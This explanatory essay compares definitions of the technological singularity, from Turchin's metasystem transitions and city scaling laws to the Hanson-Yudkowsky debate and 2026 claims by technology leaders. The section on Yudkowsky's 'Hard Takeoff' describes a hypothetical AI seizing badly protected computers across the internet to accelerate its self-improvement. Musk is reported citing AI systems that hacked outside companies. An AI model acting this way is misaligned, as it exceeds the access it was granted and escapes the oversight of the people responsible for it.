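The cyberneticist Valentin Turchin offers a more exact account, whose basic event is the metasystem transition. Cybernetics is the study of control in machines, organisms and societies. *The Metasystem Transition*, a Principia Cybernetica web page he wrote with Cliff Joslyn, describes how such a transition happens. A system exists in many copies, possibly with variations. The copies join into a larger system with a new mechanism that controls what they do and how they multiply.

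The standard example is the origin of multicellular life. At first, control meant little more than holding the cells together. Later the cells specialised and formed tissues and organs, and hormones and nerves came to control the whole body. Sharov (1998), in *Metasystem Transitions in Biology*, adds a second route, symbiosis, in which the parts start out different. The distant ancestor of our cells, for instance, took in a bacterium whose descendants now supply most of the cell's energy. Either way, cooperation has to be stable. It breaks down in cancer, when some cells escape control and multiply at the expense of the rest.

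Once the new level of control exists, the units below it tend to multiply. Principia Cybernetica (1996) gives cells as an example. After cells began to cooperate, their numbers rose until bodies reached the size of present-day animals.

One transition can also make many others possible. In *From Step to Step*, a chapter of his 1977 book, Turchin compares this to a small child at the bottom of a giant staircase. For years the child cannot climb, but once it manages the first step, it can climb the whole staircase. Similarly, humans who had learned to make a tool for cutting wood could make a tool for making that tool, and so on up to modern industry. This "stairway effect" explains how a small gain in ability could end a very long period without change.

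In *The Phenomenon of Science*, Turchin says he thinks people have already joined into a kind of "super-being" with science as its brain. He observes that population, production and science were growing at rates in the ratio 1:2:4, and compares this to an evolving animal whose muscles grow faster than its body and whose brain grows faster still. In the next transition, people's nervous systems would exchange information directly, under some higher system of control, and might merge into a single consciousness that need never die. He is not sure this will work, noting that ants have lived in societies for a very long time without anything new emerging, and he wonders whether human beings might also be "unsuitable material".

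The concept is weak because it covers so much. Turchin counts farming, smelting, the steam engine and even the stone-tipped spear as metasystem transitions, and Principia Cybernetica adds the drafting of an army and the programming language Fortran. Turchin also assumes that every qualitative change comes from a metasystem transition at some level. If so, the theory could not be refuted, because any major change would confirm it. Sandberg objects that the transition is undefined without a detailed model of how the units behave, and Turchin offers no such model that could yield a date.

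Sandberg suggests asking whether similar circumstances produce similar forms of organisation. The evolution of multicellular life is a partial answer. It arose independently at least two dozen times, but only a handful of those lineages, including animals and land plants, developed large bodies with many specialised parts. Joining up seems fairly easy, but it usually doesn't lead to the elaborate control that Turchin considers the point of it.

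### Heylighen's global brain

The idea of humanity as one thinking organism is much older than the internet. Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels, traces it in *Conceptions of a Global Brain* to nineteenth- and twentieth-century writers such as Herbert Spencer and H. G. Wells. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (2007), he tries to explain why such an organism should emerge soon. His argument starts from competition. Whoever gets the same result with less material, energy or time tends to win, so technology keeps becoming more efficient, and goods and messages travel with less loss.

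When a message passes through many people, losing slightly less of it at each step can preserve much more of it by the end. Suppose a story loses a tenth of its content each time it is passed on. After twenty people, only 12% is left, but if it loses 1% each time, 82% is left. Better communication therefore lets people affect others whom they could not have reached before.

More contact also creates more conflict, which Heylighen expects new institutions to reduce. He thinks many of these institutions grow out of *stigmergy*, unplanned cooperation through changes to a shared environment. Ants cooperate this way when they follow and reinforce each other's scent trails. People do it when they correct an online encyclopedia, or when a search engine uses their clicks to rank pages for the next visitor. Everyone can use a solution that one person leaves in the shared medium, and some solutions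 improve the medium itself, making later ones easier to find and spread. Heylighen expects this loop to turn the web and its users into a "global brain". He extrapolates a hyperbola to get a singularity around 2040, which he interprets as the moment of transition.

The mechanism is plausible, but the date deserves little confidence. Heylighen writes that his trends are mostly qualitative and can be only partly quantified. In *Global Society as Singularity*, Dobrolyubov points out that a mathematical singularity requires a single rigorously defined quantity, such as population, that can be used for the whole period. Nobody has defined such a quantity for the global brain. Dobrolyubov also reports that Korotayev, whose population model resembles Heylighen's, believes no real process reaches a singularity. Korotayev expects S-curves and would use "singularity zone" only as a metaphor for the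 passage to a new state.

Billions of people joined the web after Heylighen made his forecast, yet American productivity growth was below its long-run average from 2007 to 2019. Other things may have held growth back, but better sharing of ideas was not enough by itself to produce an "extreme acceleration of innovation".

Heylighen later used the idea against Chalmers. *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) argues that intelligence depends on a rich exchange with the world through senses and movement, so a closed computer could not improve itself to a superhuman level, and only a network of people, computers and other technologies could. This is a fair point about a sealed machine, but few developers want to build one. Language models have also become very good at mathematics and programming after learning mostly from text, which suggests that this exchange can be much more indirect than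 Heylighen assumed.

### Why a growing city needs ever faster innovation

Large cities put more people in contact than small ones, so they offer a way to measure what contact does. In *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities* (2007), the physicists Luís Bettencourt and Geoffrey West and three colleagues compared cities of different sizes. They fitted each quantity Y to the formula

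Y = Y₀X^β

where X is the city's population and Y₀ is a constant. If β is 1, a city twice as large has twice as much of Y. Above 1, it has more than twice as much.

| Quantity | β | Change per head when population doubles |
|---|---|---|
| New patents, United States | 1.27 | +21% |
| Serious crimes, United States | 1.16 | +12% |
| Total wages, United States | 1.12 | +9% |
| Household electricity, Germany | 1.00 | none |
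| Road surface, Germany | 0.83 | −11% |
| Petrol stations, United States | 0.77 | −15% |

The exponent is typically 1.15 for wealth and innovation. Doubling a city's population then multiplies its output by 2^1.15, or 2.22, so output per person rises by 11%. Crime per person also rises, while the city needs fewer roads per person.

The growth equation, in the form that Sandberg gives, assumes that a city spends its output on two things. Upkeep costs R per inhabitant each year, and adding an inhabitant costs E. Whatever is left after upkeep pays for growth:

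X′ = (Y₀/E)X^β − (R/E)X

When β is below 1, upkeep eventually absorbs all output and the city stops growing, much as an animal does. When β is above 1, output exceeds upkeep by a growing margin, and the population becomes infinite in a finite time. If β is 1.15, a city that now grows by 2% a year, but would grow by 4% without upkeep, reaches an infinite population after about 231 years.

Real cities run short of resources before they reach the singularity. Bettencourt and West argue that growth then reverses and the city collapses, unless a major innovation changes the conditions and restarts growth. The time until the next innovation is needed is proportional to 1/X^(β−1), where X is the population at the restart. At β = 1.15, a city a hundred times as large has to innovate twice as often. If the first cycle lasts a century and the population doubles in every cycle, the next three last 90,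 81 and 73 years, and infinitely many cycles fit into about a thousand years. Innovation therefore only postpones the singularity, because innovations must eventually arrive infinitely fast.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi challenged the scaling results in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (2011), which reanalysed income and output for American cities. Total output and population both vary several hundredfold between cities, so a chart of one against the other looks close to a straight line even if size has no effect on productivity. Shalizi found that population explained relatively little of the difference between cities in output per head. He attributed the remaining advantage of large cities to specialised, highly productive service industries. If those industries also serve the smaller places around them, not every city could get richer by growing.

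Shalizi also found that a logarithm fits about as well as a power law. Suppose output per head doubles between a city of 100,000 and one of 10 million. For a city of a million, a power law predicts 1.41 times the output per head of the smallest city, and a logarithm predicts 1.5 times. This 6% gap is easy to miss because cities of the same size differ by much more. But the choice affects the forecast, because the growth equation gives a singularity if output per head follows the power law and only a double exponential if it rises with the logarithm of population.

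The results also depend on where city boundaries are drawn. Elsa Arcaute and colleagues (2015), in *Constructing Cities, Deconstructing Scaling Laws*, redrew the boundaries of cities in England and Wales in many ways. Most quantities were roughly proportional to population, and where they were not, the exponent changed with the boundaries. Comparing different cities in one year also does not show how a single city changes as it grows. Jules Depersin and Marc Barthelemy (2018) followed traffic delays in about a hundred American cities for three decades and found that individual cities did not follow the curve suggested by comparing cities with one another.

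Larger cities probably make people somewhat more productive. In a 2004 survey, the economists Stuart Rosenthal and William Strange put the productivity gain from doubling a city's size at 3 to 8%. In the example above, that range would move the singularity from year 231 to between about year 310 and year 810, which is too far away for the formula to be much of a guide.

### Is the break already behind us?

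In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, a blog post he calls a "semi-crank pet notion", Shalizi (2010) identifies the singularity with the industrial revolution and says it was "over by the close of 1918". He argues that the period showed all the usual signs: technology grew exponentially and unpredictably, society and people's mentality changed beyond recognition, old limits of distance and time disappeared, and humans fused with machines.

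Shalizi thinks we already have the vast, inhuman systems that are usually expected to arrive with the singularity. Markets and bureaucracies process information and keep expanding. They are not intelligent in the way people are, but they calculate constantly, and even the people who run them are expendable.

Shalizi's argument is hard to rebut under Shanahan's definition, but it fails under Vinge's, which requires superhuman minds. Shalizi's singularity is a change in the kind of society people live in, whereas Hanson's past singularities are jumps in the growth rate.

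The date of 1918 is easier to dispute. The economic historian DeLong, who takes up Shalizi's claim, divides the change into two stages. The years from 1750 to 1870 opened up the possibilities, and those from 1870 to 2010 set the patterns into which the human world is likely to grow. Heylighen's figures for communication show why people can disagree about the date. A courier who took a month to deliver a letter carried about 0.03 bits per second, the telegraph carried 3, and optical fibre carries billions. Almost all the improvement in capacity therefore came after 1918, but most of the reduction in delay came earlier, when the telegraph cut a month to minutes.

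### Chiang's civilisation that improves itself

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks civilisations can recursively improve themselves but doubts that a single mind could. In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a 2021 essay for the *New Yorker*, he notes that people ten thousand years ago were probably born just as intelligent as we are. We can do more because we inherit their inventions, some of which are tools for thinking. Arabic numerals, for example, make multiplication much easier than Roman ones do, though switching to them doesn't make anyone more intelligent. Each generation uses such tools to invent better ones, so the recursive improvement that Good expected inside one machine has been happening across whole populations for millennia.

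Chiang then says that machines would need a population to take over this loop. A project to build an atomic bomb needs physicists, and only one person in several thousand gets a doctorate in physics. He infers that developers might have to create several thousand human-level AIs to get one equivalent to a physicist.

This last step is the weakest part of the essay, because software can be copied. A country that wants ten thousand physicists has to teach each of them for about twenty years, but a company that has trained one artificial physicist can run ten thousand copies as soon as it has the computers. According to Sandberg, Solomonoff argued in 1985 that copying would offset the high cost of training the first machine. This objection doesn't undermine the rest of Chiang's argument, because even ten thousand physicists depend on instruments, materials and funds that other people provide.

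### A society of machines

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) apply the same view to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. They call the idea of a single mind raising itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They argue that each earlier explosion of intelligence created a new collective unit. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy then stored it outside people's heads. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand the economy his accounts helped to run, so the system was in practice more intelligent than he was. They expect the next step to join billions of people with trillions of agents, and intelligence to grow "like a city".

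Their direct evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, produce what looks like a debate between several speakers who question and correct each other. When the researchers strengthened this conversational style, accuracy on hard problems improved. Models also produce more of this debate when developers reward them only for correct answers. These results are good evidence that argument improves reasoning, but weaker evidence that superintelligence needs many minds, since a single model wrote every side of the debate.

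Larger individual brains were also part of this history, although Evans and colleagues write that no earlier explosion was an upgrade to individual brains. Turchin lists skull capacities of 600 to 685 cubic centimetres for gorillas and 1,200 to 1,700 for modern humans. Group living may well have favoured larger brains, but the growth happened in individual brains. A chimpanzee brought up in a human family has access to human culture but still does not learn to talk.

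Evans and colleagues doubt that the usual training method, in which people correct a model's answers much as a parent corrects a child, can work for billions of agents. They would rely more on institutions. A courtroom functions because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, whoever fills them, and they propose similar roles for AI systems, some of which would audit others. They think efforts to prevent a single all-powerful mind are aimed at a technology that may never exist.

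### One mind in a million copies

Those who expect a single machine to dominate accept that groups can be smarter than individuals. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists a collective form, made of many smaller intellects, as one kind of superintelligence. Their reply to the social view is that a mind that can be copied removes the limits that have kept every human society slow. People take decades to train and cannot pass on a skill without teaching it. They also spend much of their time negotiating because they want different things. Copies of one program could start with the same skills and goals, share memories directly, and think as fast as the hardware allows.

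However, copies tend to make the same mistakes, which supports Evans and colleagues' view. Suppose each member of a group answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. If eleven members make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 92% of the time. If they are identical copies that make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single copy. Developers can vary the instructions or the training to make copies differ, but the copies then lose some of the easy agreement that made copying attractive.

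Part of the dispute is only about how to count minds, because a million copies of one model could be called either one mind or a society. Whichever we call them, a million copies controlled by one owner would threaten the separation of powers far more than a million agents that belong to different people and check each other.

### Predictions that could fail

Most of these accounts predict something, but it is often unclear what would count against them.

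| Account | What it predicts | What a test would need |
|---|---|---|
| Shanahan | The economy, government and law do not survive in their present form | A threshold for how much change is enough |
| Turchin | People join under a new level of control | A rule for which changes are not transitions |
| Heylighen | A global brain around 2040 | A quantity that measures it |
| Bettencourt and West | Major innovations at ever shorter intervals, or collapse | A list of major innovations that does not depend on hindsight |
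| Chiang | No explosion from one machine working alone | A limit on how much outside help the machine may use |
| Evans and colleagues | Gains mainly from organising many people and agents | A comparison with a single model that uses equal resources |

Turchin's definition covers events that hardly anyone would call a singularity. It describes many copies and a mechanism that controls both their behaviour and their number. The first army of conscripts matched that almost word for word. So does an AI agent, which can now start copies of itself, give each a subtask, decide how long each one runs and combine the results.

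The last row of the table is the easiest to test by experiment. Researchers could give the same amount of computing to one model that reasons for longer and to a team of agents with different roles, and repeat the comparison with each new generation of models. Evans and colleagues expect organisation to matter more as models improve, in which case the team's advantage would grow. A shrinking advantage would mean that single models were replacing teams.

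## How does the choice of definition change the predictions?

Two people who agree on every fact about AI, wages and population can still disagree about whether the singularity has arrived, because they define it differently. The table compares the main definitions.

| Definition | What breaks | What sets the pace | How fast it goes | Who is changed first | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
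| Intelligence explosion | The human lead in intelligence | Returns to AI research, and the supply of computers | Days to decades once AI designs AI | AI developers | AI does all AI research, yet progress does not speed up |
| Prediction horizon | Human foresight | The arrival of smarter minds | Sudden or gradual | Planners and forecasters | Long-range forecasts stay accurate after smarter minds arrive |
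| Accelerating change | The familiar pace of technology | How much each advance helps the next | Decades, with ever shorter doubling times | Early users of new technology | Doubling times stop shrinking |
| Inflexion point | The acceleration itself | How much room for growth remains | Decades or centuries | Nobody in particular | Milestones keep getting closer together |
| Human enhancement | The limits of the brain and body | Childhood, medical trials and surgery | A generation or more | Patients and the children of early users | Side effects cancel the gains |
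| Hyperbolic history | The growth of humanity as a whole | The size of the population or economy | Ever faster until a fixed date | Everyone | Growth slows as the date approaches |
| New growth mode | The economy's doubling time | A new way of producing things | A few years for the switch | Whoever adopts the new way first | The present mode lasts for many more doublings than earlier ones |
| Growth explosion | Steady economic growth | The share of tasks that machines can do | Years to decades | Owners of machines, and the workers they replace | Machines do nearly all work, yet growth stays ordinary |
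| End of paid work | Earning a living by working | The price of machines compared with wages | Decades | Workers whose tasks are cheapest to automate | Machines do most jobs more cheaply, yet most people still live on wages |
| New social organisation | Institutions, or the level at which control happens | The cost of communication and cooperation | Decades to centuries | Governments and large organisations | Unclear without a threshold for how much change is enough |

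The accelerating change and hyperbolic history definitions apply to past decades as well as future ones, so they have been tested more than most of the other definitions, and they have done poorly. Computing kept getting cheaper but without the predicted acceleration, and population stopped following von Foerster's curve. The intelligence explosion has fewer failed predictions partly because nobody has been able to test it.

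A person can also accept one definition's prediction and reject another's. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, printed in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Yudkowsky said that his institute's president, Michael Vassar, and its major donor, Peter Thiel, thought technological change was obviously not accelerating. Yudkowsky saw no conflict between this view and an intelligence explosion, since steady progress would also eventually lead to self-improving AI.

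### What the published dates refer to

| Forecast | Event | Date | Fate by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster, 1960 | Infinite population | 13 November 2026 | Missed, with 8.3 billion people alive |
| Good, 1965 | A machine that surpasses people at all intellectual work | Twentieth century | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988 | Supercomputers with human-level intelligence | By 2010 | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open |
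| Hanson, 1998 | A switch to much faster economic growth | About 2150 | Open |
| Johansen and Sornette, 2001 | The end of the present pattern of growth | 2052 ± 10 years | Open |
| Nottale and colleagues, 2001 | Economic crises that come infinitely fast | About 2080 | Open |
| Modis, 2002 | The fastest change in history | About 1990 | Disputed, and Modis has since moved the peak to around 2023 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
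| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | Open |
| Heylighen, 2007 | A global brain | About 2040 | Open, with no agreed way to measure it |
| Hanson, 2008 | Working copies of human brains in computers | About 2028–2068 | Open, but far behind machine learning |
| Roodman, 2020 | Infinite economic output | 2047 ± 16 years | Open, with growth slower than his model predicts |
| Nordhaus, 2021 | Growth above 20% a year | About 2100 | Open |

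Vinge and Kurzweil nearly agree on the timeline for machine intelligence, though their dates for the singularity are at least fifteen years apart. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029, falls within Vinge's window. His date for the singularity, 2045, refers to a later stage, when he expects the machine intelligence created in a single year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. If Kurzweil adopted Vinge's definition, his singularity would move to the early 2030s or so.

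Whether Moravec's forecast came true depends on whether it is judged by computer speed or by intelligence. He estimated that a machine would need about ten trillion calculations per second to match a human brain. Japan's Earth Simulator passed that speed in 2002, eight years earlier than he predicted, so his hardware forecast succeeded. But the machine was built to model the climate, and nobody would have called it intelligent.

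Roodman, Nordhaus and Hanson come closer to making rival forecasts, since all three concern economic output. Hanson himself reached very different dates for faster growth by starting from different models. His *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) describes a slow mode of growth, in which people's impatience to spend limits investment, and a fast mode, in which only the world's total wealth limits it. According to Sandberg, returns in the fast mode are so high that people save a very large share of their income. Hanson extrapolated the rise in savings to get his date of about 2150. Ten years later, he used his history of growth modes instead and thought the next jump was perhaps already overdue.

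Nottale and his colleagues fitted a curve to the gaps between major economic crises in the West, and on that curve the gaps shrink to zero in about 2080. This date doesn't compete with the other predictions, because even if they are right, the world might reach it with no superhuman machines and no unusual growth.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about the next big event

The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky shows how a definition can change a forecast, because they agreed about much else. It began in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared, and continued in person in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. Both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would be one of the most important developments in history. They disagreed most about whether a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson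 put the chance below 1% and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

For Hanson, a singularity is a jump in the economy's growth rate, and economists usually trace growth to many small inventions that people copy from each other. He asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that uses its own tools to improve those tools and keeps the improvements secret until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. The nearest real example he knew was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to get better at improving computers. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext to a thousand professionals. A few years later he had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a handful of great ones, and that the small ones usually come from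 a large community of builders and users.

Hanson saw the same thing in earlier growth modes. The first humans displaced their rivals almost completely, because the two groups could hardly trade or learn from each other. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking over land, and the other half from neighbours copying them. Edinburgh gained something from its early role in the Industrial Revolution but could not take over the world, because it needed suppliers and customers elsewhere. Information now leaks faster and firms depend on each other more, so he expects the next jump to be shared even more widely.

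Yudkowsky based his definition on minds. He objected to both Hanson's economic trends and Kurzweil's trends because they record what human brains have done at human speed, and so may be a poor guide to what much faster minds would do. His precedents for such a change were the first molecule that copied itself and the human brain. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one human.

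In Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008), a small project can become a large one very quickly. Suppose an AI needs fifty years to make its planned improvements, so it takes over badly protected computers across the internet. Even if ten thousand times the computing power makes it only ten times as fast, it now needs five years, and each improvement benefits every computer it controls. Yudkowsky, who had in mind "a brain in a box in a basement", added in 2011 that AI projects shared little of their code, which made them more like separate species than firms in one economy.

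Each man also thought the other was using the wrong precedents. Yudkowsky considered farming too small an event to include, and Hanson saw no reason to add the origin of life. Their definitions largely explain the disagreement, since farming was a jump in economic growth but did not create a new kind of mind. If the precedents include farming and industry, the next transition looks like something many people will share, whereas if they are only the first living things and the first humans, the winner seems likely to take everything.

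### Fast does not have to mean local

Hanson and Yudkowsky were much closer on speed than they seemed. Hanson understood Yudkowsky to mean that an AI's power would grow more than 10^20-fold within about a week, doubling every two and a half hours. He objected that hardly any specialist would expect such a rate. Yudkowsky replied that the AI might first take some years to reach the critical point, and that his main argument would hold even if the explosion took two years.

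The same growth spread over two years requires a doubling every eleven days. Hanson expects the world economy to double every week to month after the next jump. He and Yudkowsky could therefore have been describing the same speed of growth, Yudkowsky for a single project and Hanson for the whole economy.

A smooth change can also become very fast. AISafety.info cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects a "slow takeoff" that ends in hyperbolic growth. He considers an intelligence explosion very likely, though he doesn't expect it to begin with a sudden leap.

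Yudkowsky argued that a smooth, moderate rise was unlikely because self-improvement should either die out or explode. Only a very particular rate of diminishing returns would keep it at a pace comfortable for humans. The simple growth equation, X′ = gX^φ, allows a wider range of outcomes. If X starts out growing at 50% a year, then after ten years it is 12 times as large with φ = 0.5, 148 times with φ = 1 and about 1,000 times with φ = 1.1. Any of these increases would be dramatic, but people would have years to react. With φ = 2, X becomes infinite after two years.

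However, the same curves would take days if X grew by 50% a day. As in the cycle-time example for human enhancement, the timing depends heavily on how long each round takes. Yudkowsky pointed out that a processor running at two billion steps a second takes about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and 10¹⁹ in a century. Because these differ by only four factors of ten, he saw human timescales as a narrow range that an AI's progress would probably fall outside. His argument is weakened by the fact that AI research involves more than thinking. With current methods, developers need about three months to train a new model, and until that changes, a purely software-driven explosion is unlikely to be over in a week.

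### Who has turned out to be right?

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw how AI would develop. Hanson expected copies of human brains to come first, and Yudkowsky expected programs that people wrote by hand after a few deep insights. Machine learning, which trains networks on huge amounts of data, has advanced faster than either approach.

So far, the AI industry looks more like Hanson's forecast. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson's view that each technology provides a starting point for the next, as mechanical gears did for the steam engine and the steam engine for railways. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind most language models, and their competitors built on it. The largest models need enormous numbers of chips from specialised suppliers, so a small team in a basement could not train one. Several companies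 also have models of similar ability.

Yudkowsky was closer to the truth than Hanson about how general the methods would be. He thought intelligence depended mostly on design, while Hanson doubted that design mattered so much compared with accumulated knowledge. Very similar networks have since learned to translate, program and prove theorems. But they need far more text than any person could read, whereas Yudkowsky expected a well-designed mind to learn more than a human from less data.

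Both have also changed their views. AISafety.info reports that Yudkowsky now thinks ordinary improvements by human researchers may produce dangerous leaps before AI self-improvement gets under way. Such a leap could still be sudden, but it wouldn't be the intelligence explosion Good described. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away, partly because progress rarely comes in large lumps. As evidence, he pointed to how citations are spread across many papers in every academic field. But citations measure attention, and papers' effects on what machines can do may be spread much more unevenly. His estimate now looks far too long.

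Hanson's more recent arguments still start from the economy. In Hanson and Hanania's *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (2023), he says that companies are already a kind of superintelligence and that they improve only slowly. That is true, but companies depend on human employees whose brains they can't redesign or copy. Yudkowsky's forecast is about what happens when that limit disappears, so the slow progress of companies is weak evidence against it.

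An economist's approach can lead to even more scepticism than Hanson's. A 2013 post on Econlib, an economics website, agrees that superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places if it came at all, but expresses surprise that Hanson finds it plausible. It argues that observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination. Relying on observation is usually sensible, but it would have led someone in 1700 to dismiss the possibility of the Industrial Revolution.

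Hanson has predicted more accurately who builds AI, and Yudkowsky how much a general method can do. Their main disagreement remains open because people still direct most AI research. A company that leads by a few months today might keep the same lead, lose it, or be far ahead by the time AI does most of the research.

The two forecasts also lead to different precautions. Hanson advised anyone who fears a single winner to favour things that keep competitors close together, such as shared standards and leaks of information. Yudkowsky's priority was to give the first self-improving AI the right goals, since there might be no second chance. The advice conflicts because leaks that narrow the leader's advantage also help careless teams build a dangerous system.

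### Three futures that separate the definitions

Consider three possible futures:

- *Superhuman research:* AI outperforms every human scientist and designs its own successors, but weak links elsewhere keep economic growth at 3% a year.
- *Mass automation:* machines do most jobs about as well as a competent person, but none is smarter than the best humans. The economy grows by 25% a year.
- *Long lives:* medicine holds every adult's yearly risk of death at 1 in 1,000, so people live for another thousand years on average. AI and economic growth stay as they are today.

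| Definition | Superhuman research | Mass automation | Long lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence | Yes | No | No |
| Chalmers: AI that rapidly builds ever smarter AI | Yes, if the improvement continues | No | No |
| Kurzweil: technological change so fast that it ruptures history | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Nordhaus: growth above 20% a year | No | Yes | No |
| Hanson: a jump to a new growth mode | No | Doubtful | No |
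| Chace: most people cannot earn a living | No | Probably | No |
| Shanahan: institutions do not survive in their present form | Unclear | Probably | Unclear |
| De Grey: medicine outpaces ageing (the Methuselarity) | No | No | Yes |

Kurzweil gets a "partly" in every column because he expects all three changes together, and each future contains only one. Hanson's entry is doubtful because growth of 25% a year would be a much smaller jump than farming or industry brought. At that rate, the economy would double about every three years, roughly six times as fast as it did between 2000 and 2019.

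If AI could do superhuman research, the most urgent concerns would be whether its goals are safe, who controls it, and whether anyone can steal it or use it to make weapons. Growth figures would not show these dangers, since output would still take 23 years to double. A government that waited for an economic boom before regulating AI would probably act too late.

Mass automation would make the distribution of income the main problem. *Disbelieve?* (2024), an essay on the "Economic Singularity", predicts that automation will create new kinds of work, but that machines will do most of it better than people too. In that case retraining would not help for long, and people would need shares in the machines or payments from the state. The supply of energy and raw materials would also become a concern, because the economy would grow more than ninefold in ten years.

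Mass automation probably could not last without leading to superhuman research. AI research is also a job, and machines that did it as well as people could work on better machines. Automation would not lead to superhuman research only if AI stopped improving at about the human level. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely, because human thinking has many visible flaws that a designer could correct. Hanson replied that he could see that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to build a car. Noticing a flaw is indeed much easier than fixing it, but that is no reason for progress to stop at the human level in particular. The events described by these separate definitions may well cause each other.

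Medicine alone could give people long lives. The political questions would be who gets the treatment, when people retire, and how young people get promoted if nobody leaves their job. Overpopulation would be a slower problem than many people expect. About 132 million babies are born each year, so even if nobody died, the world's population would grow by 1.6% a year, more slowly than it did in the 1960s.

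## Has it begun, and by whose definition?

Since 2025, several leaders of technology companies have said that the singularity has begun. Few defined the word, so the reader usually has to infer a definition from the evidence they gave.

### What the speakers claimed

Sam Altman (2025), the head of OpenAI, opened his June essay *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He does not define the singularity, but he describes a feedback loop in which people use AI to do research faster and some of that research produces better AI. He calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and concedes that it differs from a system that rewrites its own code without human help.

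Elsewhere in the essay, Altman sounds more like Kurzweil, writing that progress is "one smooth curve" and that the singularity "happens bit by bit". This fits badly with an event horizon, and so does his prediction of life beyond it, where people in the 2030s still love their families and swim in lakes. He also correctly predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of novel insights. On 25 July 2026 he said on the Relentless podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". The journalist Harsh Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, considers the essay more careful than the remark.

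Elon Musk wrote on X in January that we had entered the singularity, the Free Press Journal reports, and on 22 July he posted "We are in the Singularity". According to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, he pointed to AI systems that had hacked outside companies and solved open problems in mathematics. His examples imply that the singularity begins when machines exceed the limits people had assumed for them. By that test, it could have begun in 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world chess champion.

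Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious. On 20 May he said that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity", and he described present AI agents as a dress rehearsal. News stories often list him with Altman and Musk, but his description of a rehearsal suggests that the singularity has not yet begun.

The payments company Stripe dates the start of the singularity to 1 January 2026. In Stripe's *Opening remarks and product keynote* on 29 April, its chief executive Patrick Collison welcomed customers to "day 119 of the singularity". He admitted to being "a bit tongue in cheek", then showed a chart of new businesses on Stripe that climbed steeply from January. Stripe (2026) made the claim seriously in a letter to investors on 19 August, saying that 1 January "marked the beginning of the singularity" and that the company had been operating on that basis. Stripe calls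 the term "fuzzy" but justifies the date by "a large inflection in long-run trends", such as the creation of new firms. This resembles Hanson's definition, a jump in the growth rate, except that Stripe counts firms instead of output.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a lecture on the singularity at the International Monetary Fund's annual meetings in Bangkok on 17 October 2026. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) describes a future in which AI drastically speeds up science and technology as a whole, so that people struggle to keep up. Clark said that 2026 had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun".

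Clark quoted Vinge in support, but Vinge's sentence is about progress driven by "greater-than-human intelligence", and Clark leaves that condition out of his definition. In an interview with Wisdom of Crowds earlier in the year, Clark said recursive self-improvement might arrive this decade and named 2028 when pressed. His singularity therefore starts about two years before the event that Good and Chalmers use to define theirs. A speaker in Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman* similarly placed us in the "slow part before it elbows up with self-improvement".

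### Has science sped up?

Clark argues that AI can now do some research itself, which could reverse the long trend of ideas becoming harder to find. His examples include new solutions in mathematics, viruses that researchers designed from scratch with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely.

The evidence is strongest in mathematics. In July, Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about which polynomial functions can be reversed by other polynomials. Mathematicians checked the counterexample. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) lists later results, including a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which has been open since 1859. An Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released the proof in late November, and it was still unconfirmed when Bauschard wrote.

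Bauschard defines the singularity as a loop in which AI produces new knowledge, some of which helps build better AI. His best example is an OpenAI proof about multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), the basic operation of modern AI. With the previous record method, the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n^2.37. The proof lowers the exponent to at most 2.25. Independent mathematicians have written up the argument and extended it.

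For tables with 10,000 rows, the lower exponent alone would cut the work to about a third. But the exponent leaves out a constant multiplier, which has made all the recent record methods far too slow to use on real computers. The proof is impressive mathematics by an AI, but it doesn't yet show that AI has made AI cheaper.

Mathematics is also one of the fields where results are easy to check, whereas a drug that AI designs in a week still needs years of trials. Clark's definition covers all of science, and nobody has a good measure of how fast science advances. He said the general speed-up would come "in the coming years". He may well be right that the speed-up has begun in mathematics, but for the other sciences his evidence is a set of promising examples.

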